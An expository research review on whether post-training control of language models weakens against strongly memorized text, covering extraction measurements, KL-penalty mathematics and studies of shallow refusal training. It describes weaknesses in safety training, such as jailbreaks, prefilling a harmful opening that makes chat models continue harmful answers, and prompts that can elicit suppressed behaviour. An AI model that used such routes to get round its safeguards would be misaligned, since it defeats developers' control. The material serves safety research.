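# Does post-training control weaken against strongly memorized text?

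## Memorized text, post-training and the question

Large language models memorize some passages of their training text so well that they continue them almost word for word when given the opening words. Developers then train the models further to follow instructions and decline certain requests, a stage called post-training. Occasionally, the behavior taught in post-training conflicts with a memorized passage. The question is whether post-training becomes less reliable as memorization gets stronger.

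Suppose a user asks a model for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the first words, "Absence makes the heart grow". Nearly every copy of that sentence in the training text ends in "fonder", but the instruction calls for "heavy". The example comes from Memo Trap, a set of such prompts in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). A model that writes "heavy" has achieved an override, which means it has followed the instruction instead of writing the familiar continuation.

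### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which only continues text. After "Absence makes the heart grow", it puts most of its probability on "fonder", because that word followed the phrase in the training text.

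Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes the model's behaviour. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, which can include refusals. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), SFT uses next-token prediction, as pretraining does, so only the training data is new.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes answers more probable if the reward model scores them highly. Developers typically add a KL penalty, which *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) includes in its account of RLHF. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference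 model, usually the same model before RLHF.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. It also generates no new answers during training (*Large Language Models*, 2026), so it needs less compute. Some recipes add a final phase that replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as whether a sum is correct.

All of these steps change the weights by way of examples or scores. None of them finds a particular stored passage and deletes it.

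### Memorization, extraction and strength

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, call training data memorized when it has left so strong an imprint on the weights that the model may be able to reproduce it. Researchers usually measure memorization by extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. Courts have begun to consider this distinction. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT itself incorporated a copy of certain song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite result for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

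A memorized continuation is a stretch of training text that the model reproduces word for word, or nearly so, when given the text that precedes it. Recitation is outputting such a continuation, whether or not anyone asked for it.

Memorization comes in degrees. The natural measure of its strength is the probability that the base model gives to the whole continuation, and that is a product:

p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

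Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Running the model once over the text gives all of these probabilities, without sampling. Because the factors are multiplied, small differences per token compound into very large differences over a passage.

| Probability of each token | 50-token passage | 100-token passage | Average tries to get the 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
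| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | about 38,000 |

A model that assigns each correct token a probability of 0.9 will almost never recite the whole passage by ordinary sampling. If post-training lowered each token's probability from 0.999 to 0.9, the change would be hard to notice in any single word, but recitation of the passage would nearly stop. A large drop in recitation can therefore come from a fairly small change in the model.

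Older tests ignored these gradations. They took the likeliest token at every step (greedy decoding) and checked whether the result matched. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which this method misses memorized text. For one 50-token passage, the model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at every position except the 37th, where it ranked it second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and did not return to the passage. Ordinary sampling reproduced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries. A passage of probability p appears at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so p can be used to calculate how likely a user is to see the text.

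Exact matching also undercounts memorized text, because a model can memorize a passage and still change a few words when reproducing it. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that 1.42% of the Wikipedia sequences they tried could be extracted verbatim from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% when they also allowed a few changed tokens. For some sequences, the exact text had a probability of zero, while the near-exact versions had a combined probability above 0.85.

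### Why fifty tokens

A match between a model's output and its training text shows memorization only if the text is too long to guess. The field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at roughly 37 words. Each additional word multiplies the number of ways the sentence could have gone, so coincidence soon becomes implausible. Shorter matches may be stock phrases, or the model may have copied the words from the prompt, which is not evidence about its training.

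Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much the length of the continuation matters. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before OLMo 2 32B's training cutoff and 5,000 from after it, which the model should not have been able to memorize, and asked it to continue each from a 50-token prompt. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones. With 50-token continuations, it completed 0.74% of the older passages and one of the 5,000 newer ones, whose text turned out to be in the training data.

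The 50-token test, in other words, raised no genuine false alarm.

By this standard, the proverb about absence is too short, at a handful of tokens, to be evidence of extraction, though few would doubt that models have learned it. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. An automated search for prompts gets Llama 2 13B to produce the line, but the same search succeeds with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training, so success with the Gretzky line doesn't settle whether the model memorized it. In tests that use proverbs, the instruction likewise competes with both memorization and the plain predictability of the text. The minimum length is also disputed for fine-tuned models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) counts runs of five words and offers a control for chance overlap, which Cooper considers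 inadequate.

The same comparison with unseen text also reveals memorized passages that no one could extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author as the baseline. Passages covering 68.5% of the older book had higher probabilities than any passage in the later one, but only 12.3% of the older book would come out verbatim within 100,000 tries. A passage right at the baseline threshold, with a probability of 10^-21, would need about 3 × 10^21 tries. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Failure to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it.

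### What makes memorization stronger

The classic measurements come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They worked with GPT-Neo, a family of base models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, and with the Pile, the public collection of text and code behind it. They prompted each model with all but the last 50 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether greedy decoding gave exactly those 50. Extraction rose with three things, each time roughly in step with the logarithm:

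- Model size. A tenfold larger model reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sequences.
- Repetition. Models rarely recited sequences that occurred only a few times in the training data, and recited far more of those that occurred hundreds of times.
- Prompt length. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-represented repeated text in this sample, so these shares don't apply to the training data as a whole. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile. To test whether the sequences were merely predictable, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo of similar size.

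Model size and repetition in the training data affect what is stored in the weights, while a longer prompt only makes the model reproduce more of it. Comparisons of how strongly two texts are memorized therefore have to use prompts of the same length.

The pattern is much less consistent across model families. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on a partly different collection with duplicates removed, reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. T5 models reproduced sequences that occurred about 140 times more often than some that occurred more frequently, apparently because many of the sequences in the first group were mostly blank space. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) again found a near-logarithmic rise in memorization with model size, but also found that a more capable model need not memorize at a higher rate.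 Model size is therefore a poor proxy for how strongly a model has memorized a given text, and a study that compares small models with large ones also varies much else.

### Whole books

Memorization is also uneven, which averages don't show. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, used the first 50 tokens as the prompt and computed the probability that the model would produce the other 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, or about 0.87 per token. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one extracted passage.

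Most models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of sequences on average across Books3, the collection of pirated books from which the test titles came, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3%, and 43% of that book lay in passages with a probability of at least one half. Its coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, two models of similar size from other companies. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author is suing Meta, was below 0.4% for every model.

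The controls make chance an unlikely explanation for these figures. In a 2025 novel, too recent to be in the Llama models' training data, only the copyright notice and popular quotations crossed the threshold.

Cooper and colleagues then tried to recover a whole book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue 50 tokens at a time with beam search, a method that tracks several candidate continuations and keeps the most probable. Once the opening had dropped out of the prompt, the model was continuing only from its own earlier output. The researchers intervened only to supply the next chapter heading whenever the model signalled the end of the text. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting.

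The study shows how strong memorization can get, and that it varies by orders of magnitude between books in the same model. It provides no evidence about post-training, because it tested only models that continue text, not chatbots.

### Four questions

Cooper notes that models aligned to behave like chatbots seldom emit training data under the standard tests, but that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the alignment training) and further fine-tuning can bring it out. A model may fail to emit training data because it has lost the text, because it refuses to reproduce it, or because it answers the fragment it receives instead of continuing it. The title question therefore divides into four questions.

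Refusal means that the model itself declines to reproduce a text. It is a different safeguard from an output filter, which is separate software that detects and blocks copied text. To test directly whether refusal fails more often for more strongly memorized text, researchers could grade passages by how strongly the base model memorized them, request each in the same words, and count how often the post-trained model declines.

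Does the model recite more text once refusal has failed? This question covers only requests the model did not refuse, and the measures are the length and accuracy of the recitation.

If post-training makes a model recite a memorized text less often but the text can still be recovered from the weights, the training has suppressed the memory without removing it. To tell suppression from removal, researchers have to look at probabilities inside the model or try to recover the text.

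Does a model follow an instruction less often as the familiar continuation that conflicts with it gets stronger? In the "heavy" and "fonder" example, the model has no reason to refuse. A model could therefore reliably refuse to recite novels and still give a proverb its familiar ending when told to use another.

It is easy to mistake a larger yield of text for weaker refusal, because the figure that most tests produce combines them:

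chance of recitation = chance that refusal fails × chance of recitation once it has failed

Suppose a model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.999 in one novel and 0.9 in another, and post-training has not changed those probabilities. A user requests a 100-token passage from each novel 100 times, and the model refuses 90 times in both cases. The remaining ten requests yield about nine copies of the passage from the first novel and practically none from the second. A tester who counts copied passages will record nine failures against zero and conclude that refusal is weaker against strongly memorized text, although the model refused equally often for both novels. An output filter can distort the count in the opposite direction. It blocks only copied text, so it will block the first novel far more often than the second, and a tester who mistakes those blocks for refusals will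 conclude that the model refuses more often when the text is strongly memorized.

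## What the mathematics of post-training predicts

RLHF with a KL penalty can be solved exactly. The solution gives the reward needed to make a model produce something other than a memorized continuation. This reward grows slowly with memorization strength. It is less certain that real training reaches this solution.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let p(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

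average reward under π − β × KL(π, p)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over responses from the new model. The coefficient β sets how much reward the developers will give up to stay near the reference model.

The maximum comes from differentiating with respect to each π(y) while keeping the probabilities' sum at one, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in a few lines. Setting the derivative to zero gives

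r(y) − β × (ln(π(y)/p(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

where λ is a constant, the same for every response, that enforces the sum. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained model is the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and the trained model as the updated belief. On this reading, a memorized passage is a very confident prior. The derivation takes the reward as given and allows any probability distribution, including ones that no setting of the weights could produce. Korbak, Perez and Buckley also concede that their account doesn't yet explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments.

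### The price of an override

Call the memorized continuation m and the response that the developers want a. Dividing one optimal probability by the other removes Z:

π(a)/π(m) = (p(a)/p(m)) × exp(Δr/β)

Here Δr is the reward for a minus the reward for m. For the trained model to prefer a by 99 to 1, the reward gap has to satisfy

Δr/β = ln 99 + ln(p(m)/p(a))

| p(m) | p(a) | Δr/β for even odds | Δr/β for 99:1 |
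|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00001 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00001 | 10.8 | 15.4 |

Making the alternative a thousand times rarer raises the required change from 9.2 to 16.1, while lowering the memorized continuation's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 reduces it by only 0.7. The rarity of the alternative therefore matters much more than the probability of the memorized continuation. The required change grows only logarithmically, by 2.3 for each tenfold drop in the alternative's probability.

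However, the probability of the desired response, p(a), can't exceed 1 − p(m), where p(m) is the probability of the memorized passage. If the passage has a probability of 0.99999, all other responses share only 0.00001, so post-training must greatly increase the probability of the desired one. Weak memorization doesn't guarantee that a smaller increase will be enough, because a model can assign low probability to both the passage and a refusal. The number of acceptable responses also matters. A refusal can be worded in many ways, and if they all earn the same reward, their probabilities add up, whereas an instruction to end the proverb with "heavy" allows only one response.

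GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the same relation and check it in a small simulation. They gave a common response a reward of 0.75 and a response about one-seventh as likely a reward of 1. The formula predicted that the rarer response would overtake the common one once β fell below about 0.13. In the simulation, this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

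The reward difference needed to reach 16.1 depends on β. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value, which makes a difference of 0.016 enough. With β at 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, Δr/β can't exceed 10. The trained model then picks an alternative that started at a probability of 0.01 over a memorized continuation at 0.99 in 99.6% of cases. With the same reward and penalty, it picks an alternative that started at 0.00001 in only about 18% of cases.

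If the reward doesn't favor the alternative over the memorized text, no value of β will raise the alternative's relative probability. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. A reward model that scores an exact quotation as highly as a paraphrase therefore won't change their relative probabilities.

A finite reward also cannot bring a response's probability to zero. Korbak and colleagues mention hard rules as an alternative, such as discarding every unacceptable sample and drawing again. This also takes a lot of computation when the text is strongly memorized. If the memorized continuation has a probability of 0.99, the program needs 100 draws on average to get anything else, and at 0.99999 it needs 100,000.

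The logarithmic dependence is specific to the reverse KL penalty. Some developers use the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the new model's, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that the popular algorithm GRPO may have done so by accident. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under a forward penalty the required gap stays bounded however rare the alternative is. With only two possible responses, the required Δr/β is about 99 when p(a) is 0.01 and about 100 when it is 0.00001. The gap therefore barely depends on memorization strength, but it is far larger than the 9.2 and 16.1 required under the reverse penalty.

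### Refusing at the start or breaking off midway

The formula above applies to whole responses, but models write one token at a time. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the optimum has the same form at every step, with the reward replaced by the expected value of continuing after each token. The odds formula therefore also applies to single tokens.

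At the start of a response, the reference model spreads its probability over several plausible openings, but fifty tokens into a memorized passage it puts nearly all of it on one word. Suppose it gives a refusal a probability of one in 100 at the start and one in ten million midway. To make the odds of refusal 99 to 1, post-training must then raise the natural log-odds by 9.2 at the start and 20.7 midway.

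A model that can break off midway has many chances to do so, so post-training can raise the probability of stopping by less at each token than if there were only one chance. Over a 100-token passage, a 4.5% chance at each token is enough to interrupt the recitation 99% of the time. If that chance starts at one in ten million, post-training must raise the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of stopping by 13.1 at every position. The model would still copy about 20 tokens on average before stopping.

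*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses a training penalty for not turning back partway through a harmful response. At the optimum, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of "recovery tokens" such as "Sorry". The amount needed to make them likely grows as log(1/p), where p is their probability in the base model, and Young warns that it may become impractically large deep into a response. The result assumes that training can set the probabilities at each position freely, which shared weights may not allow.

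### Learning from samples

Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that the model writes. If the alternative to the memorized text has a probability of 0.01, it appears at least once in 47% of batches of 64 samples. If its probability is 0.00001, it appears in about 0.06% of batches, and it takes about 69,000 samples to have a 50% chance of seeing it at least once.

The signal would be faint even with unlimited samples. In a model with just two outcomes, the slope of the average reward with respect to the log-odds is

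p(a) × (1 − p(a)) × Δr

The factor in front of Δr is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.00001, or 25,000 times smaller, when the alternative has that probability. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt nearly vanishes when the model's responses all earn nearly the same reward. The result extends to PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the overall step, but prompts with more varied rewards still dominate it.

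If the alternative starts at a probability of 0.01, following that slope to even odds takes about 108 units of training, assuming the step size times Δr is one and there is no KL penalty. Starting from 0.00001 takes about 100,000 units. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the inverse of the starting probability, whereas the reward gap needed at the optimum grows only with the logarithm of that inverse.

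The slow start comes from the lack of a signal in favor of the rare alternative, not from the KL penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that in a two-outcome model the penalty's pull is proportional to how far the log-odds have moved from the reference model, so it is zero at the start.

Real training also departs from the formula. Developers often stop early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model reaches a chosen divergence. Lambert cautions in a lecture on RLHF that the formula holds only if the objective includes the penalty, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards sometimes omits it. Without the penalty, the reference model only determines where training starts.

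### How supervised fine-tuning differs

In SFT, the developers supply the response, so the model doesn't have to generate it first. For each target token, the gradient raises the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to 1 − p(a), and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own token's current probability. The logit of a target with probability 0.00001 therefore gets nearly the maximum increase, roughly 100,000 times the increase from the policy gradient for a reward difference of one. Most of the decrease falls on the memorized token's logit, because that token is the most probable alternative. In the same two-outcome model, SFT brings the target to even odds after 5.6 units of training if it starts at a probability of 0.01, and after 12.5 if it starts at 0.00001.

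Papers disagree about whether this push is too strong. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as a policy gradient weighted by 1/p(a), where p(a) is the model's probability for the target, and attributes SFT's weaker generalization to the very large weights on improbable targets. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the weight cancels in expectation, because the model would sample that target only with probability p(a). The push on the logits is large but bounded.

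The order of training therefore matters. The reference model in RLHF is usually the one that SFT produced, not the base model. If SFT has already raised the probability of a refusal from 0.00001 to 0.01, reinforcement learning will sample a refusal in nearly half of its batches, and the increase in log-odds needed to reach 99:1 falls from 16.1 to about 9.2. SFT may also move the model too far. *SRFT* (2025) tracked a mathematics model's output probabilities during training and found that reinforcement learning after SFT moved the model back toward the base model. A similar shift could undo some of SFT's gains against a memorized passage, though the experiment didn't test memorized text.

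SFT's weakness is coverage. It trains only on the contexts in its examples, and refusals that begin at the first token never show the model a half-recited passage. Passages outside the examples change only through shared weights. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example changes the model's predictions on others. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out their method, the change after one small step is a product of three terms:

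- the model's error on the training example;
- how similarly the two prompts respond to changes in the weights;
- an adjustment for the model's current probabilities on the other prompt.

This is a first-order approximation, so it becomes less accurate with larger steps. It also doesn't imply that refusal training will raise the log-odds of refusing equally on all memorized passages. But suppose training raised them by 10 on every passage. The model would then refuse 99.6% of the time on passages where the probability of refusal started at 0.01, and about 18% of the time where it started at 0.00001, as in the earlier example. Even if refusal training generalized uniformly, control would still be weakest on the most strongly memorized passages.

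### How DPO differs

DPO has the same optimum as KL-penalized reinforcement learning but trains on ready-made pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its loss for a pair is −ln σ(βM), where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability and M is how much the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen since training began. The loss pushes M up with strength β × σ(−βM). M starts at zero, so the initial push is β/2 for every pair, and a preferred response with a probability of 0.00001 gets the same initial push as one with a probability of 0.01.

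M measures only the change from the reference model, so the loss doesn't indicate whether the preferred response has become more likely than the other. Raising M to 10 on every pair would produce the same split between 99.6% and 18%.

The loss also does not determine the probability of each response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, attribute this to its use of the difference between the two responses, which lets both become more likely, or both less likely, while the margin between them widens. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that DPO often makes the preferred response less likely. Ren and Sutherland call one mechanism behind this the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of nearly all the others and shifts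 it to whichever response was already the most likely. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), the squeezing effect occurs when the rejected response is already improbable.

If a recitation is the most likely response, training against an improbable response could make the recitation even more likely. Training against an exact copy could shift probability to a copy that differs only by a comma. Both predictions are deductions from the mechanism, not measured results.

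### Why later tokens change less

Researchers have observed that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. They disagree about the cause, which matters for memorized text because only some of the explanations involve the model's confidence.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that SFT and DPO mostly change the early tokens of a response because the base model is already confident about the later ones. The paper assumes that, after some position, the base model gives every next token in the training response a probability above 1 − ε. It proves that the gradients of those later probabilities are at most proportional to the square root of 2ε, provided that derivatives are bounded and steps are small. The paper's measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. On 256 harmful requests, each paired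 with a refusal and a harmful answer, two Llama models became much more confident after the opening tokens. However, the paper counts probabilities of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, and these are far from certainty.

Memorized passages fit the assumption much better. In a DPO pair where the preferred response refuses and the rejected one recites 100 tokens, the push against each recited token is proportional to one minus its probability. The responses diverge at the first token, and the other 99 contribute a total of about 0.1 if each has a probability of 0.999, or 9.9 if each has a probability of 0.9. The first update would therefore have little direct effect on a strongly memorized passage and a much larger one on a weakly memorized passage. The model could learn to refuse at the start while the strongly memorized passage stayed intact in its weights.

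This argument applies only to tokens that the model already predicts. If a training example interrupts a passage with a refusal as the target, the model gives that target a low probability, so SFT changes the model strongly toward it. Lyu and colleagues propose training on such examples.

Young explains the same pattern by the point at which a response's harm is determined. The gradient at each position is the covariance between the response's expected harm and the direction in weight space that makes the chosen token more likely. Once the early tokens have determined how harmful the response will be, later tokens don't change the expected harm, so the gradient at their positions is exactly zero. Training may still change the later tokens because all positions share weights, but Young proves that these changes are uncorrelated with harm.

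The theorem fits recitation less well than it fits a request for dangerous instructions, because each additional copied sentence can increase the harm, so formally the opening words don't determine it. But a model that gives each memorized token a probability of 0.999 rarely departs from the text, so its samples contain little variation to learn from. Stronger memorization should therefore make the training signal fade earlier. Young's proof considers one prompt at a time and assumes a fixed, known measure of harm, but a real reward model may not recognize copied text at all.

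Other explanations do not depend on confidence. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) cites the human habit of refusing in the first words, the KL penalty and the strong influence of early tokens on later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they affect all later predictions. If position were the only cause, refusal training would change memorized and ordinary text by the same small amount at the same token position. A larger change in ordinary text would support the confidence explanation.

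### What a prompt can bring back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what remains possible after training has made a behaviour rare. They model the language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with the remaining weight. They assume that the bad component behaves badly after any prompt, and that each of its sentences sets it apart from the good one by an average KL divergence of at least d. Under these assumptions, some prompt can bring the whole model's behaviour within ε of the bad component's, and its length in sentences is

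(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

Because of the same logarithm, developers gain little by making the bad component rarer. Making it ten times rarer adds 2.3/d sentences to the required prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimate d at 5 to 20 for Llama models, which makes the addition less than half a sentence.

The theorem proves only that such a prompt exists, not how often ordinary users would come across one. Researchers also cannot separate a real model into two components, so Wolf and colleagues used models fine-tuned toward opposite behaviours as stand-ins. They tested traits such as agreeableness, not memorized passages. They found that d was about five times larger for the RLHF model than for the pretrained one, and conjectured that RLHF makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

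## Token-level and internal comparisons of base and post-trained models

Standard post-training changes the first few words of a response far more than the rest. A model trained this way should be better at not starting a recitation than at stopping one partway through. Some other methods change more of the response, so this weakness isn't inherent to post-training. Researchers have looked inside models for the parts that recall memorized text and the parts that produce refusals, but in separate experiments on different models.

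### Comparing two models on the same text

Researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version by feeding both the same text. At each position, they record the probability each model assigns to every possible next token, then add the text's actual next token and repeat. Both models receive the same preceding text, so any difference between their predictions comes from post-training. A common measure of that difference is the KL divergence, which is zero where the predictions are identical.

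In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) generated responses to 1,000 prompts with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, always taking its most likely token, and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. Two other pairs, each a base model and a version trained with SFT, gave similar results. The tokens outside the top three mostly expressed style or caution, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". The two models usually agreed on the words that carried facts.

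The two models also agreed more as the response went on. The KL divergence fell, and the base model's probability for the chat model's chosen token rose to nearly one by the end. This fits what Lyu and colleagues argue, that post-training changes little where the base model is already confident, but doesn't confirm it, because that probability rises whenever the two models agree, whatever the reason. A better test would group tokens by how confident the base model was in its own first choice, then compare the groups at the same position in the response.

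Rankings can also miss the changes that matter most for memorized text. The earlier drop in per-token probability from 0.999 to 0.9 nearly stops recitation of a long passage, but a comparison of rankings would show no change because both models still rank the same token first at every position.

### Change at the start of a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the divergence between base and chat models on text that a post-trained model would normally refuse to write. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ran Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and their chat versions over these answers. In both families, the KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

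The models' refusals also depended on a few stock openings. On the same set of requests, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then placed openings like these at the start of the base models' responses. Without them, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With them, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Only the opening changed, which is evidence that it caused the drop. The base models had already learned how to continue a refusal and only needed to be given the opening words.

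Lin and colleagues also found that some strong base models matched or outscored chat models in their tests of ordinary requests when the prompt included three example answers and a set of general instructions.

A response's opening can also make refusal less likely. When a response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With the first 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. The model refused nearly all such requests when it wrote the opening itself. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write SFT examples don't begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a partial harmful answer for the reward model to penalize.

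To test this, they fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time the refusal came first, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original responses to preserve its other behaviour. The KL divergence rose at later positions, and the rate of harmful continuations dropped to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. They tried this on only one model, which had already been post-trained.

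### What this predicts for recitation

Suppose a base model gives every token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.999. Refusal training then cuts the first token's probability to 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged. The training strongly controls whether the model starts the passage, so a user who asks for it now gets it about once in 1,100 tries. But if the first token is already in place, the training has almost no control over the rest, and the model produces the other 99 tokens about 91% of the time.

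Weaker memorization would make this less of a problem. If each token of the passage had a probability of 0.9, the model would stray from the passage after about nine tokens on average, even without a refusal.

This is still a prediction, because Qi and colleagues used newly written answers, not memorized passages, which may be harder to interrupt.

A graph of KL divergence can't show whether post-training control weakens, because a small divergence repeated at many positions can stop a recitation. In the earlier example, raising the probability of a refusal from 1% to 99% at the start of a response produces a divergence of 4.5 there. Raising it from one in ten million to 4.5% at every token of a 100-token passage also stops about 99% of recitations before the end, yet the divergence at each position is only 0.54. A model with both changes would show a tall spike followed by a low plateau,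 which could be mistaken for weak control over the later tokens. Tests that start partway through a response, like those of Qi and colleagues, are more informative.

### Methods that change more of the response

Two studies from late 2026 found change spread over many more positions. Both trained models to reason about a request before answering it.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that already wrote out their reasoning. Its safety reward had four parts: recognizing a harmful request in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content throughout, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and offering something useful. The KL divergence from the original model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts but stayed low on general prompts.

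They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, but with a single reward for a safe response. On a test that scores reasoning and answers separately, 98.75% of its final answers passed but only 27.25% of its reasoning did, compared with 98.88% and 77.92% for the full method. The choice of algorithm can't explain the gap, but the reward may not explain all of it, because the full method also included a round of SFT and a different selection of training prompts.

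Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. They compared each model before and after this training, using the same instructions. The two versions differed throughout the assessment, differed most around the decision, and differed progressively less during the reply. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. Removing the decision step from the format did more damage than any other change they tried, even though the assessment and the reward remained.

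A model like this might evaluate a request for a memorized passage more carefully before starting. But the fading difference suggests the training would add little control once recitation has begun.

The depth of the change therefore depends on the method, and especially on what the examples and rewards cover. Qi and colleagues deepened it with plain SFT by changing where refusals appeared in the training examples. The curves from the two 2026 studies aren't directly comparable with theirs. Both newer studies started from models that had already been post-trained, so their curves leave out whatever that earlier training changed. Much of the change they measured was also in the reasoning before an answer, while Qi and colleagues measured it inside harmful answers. None of the three studies used memorized passages.

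### Where models recall memorized text

These language models pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each position. Each layer adds its results to a running internal state, and the model computes the next-token probabilities from the final state.

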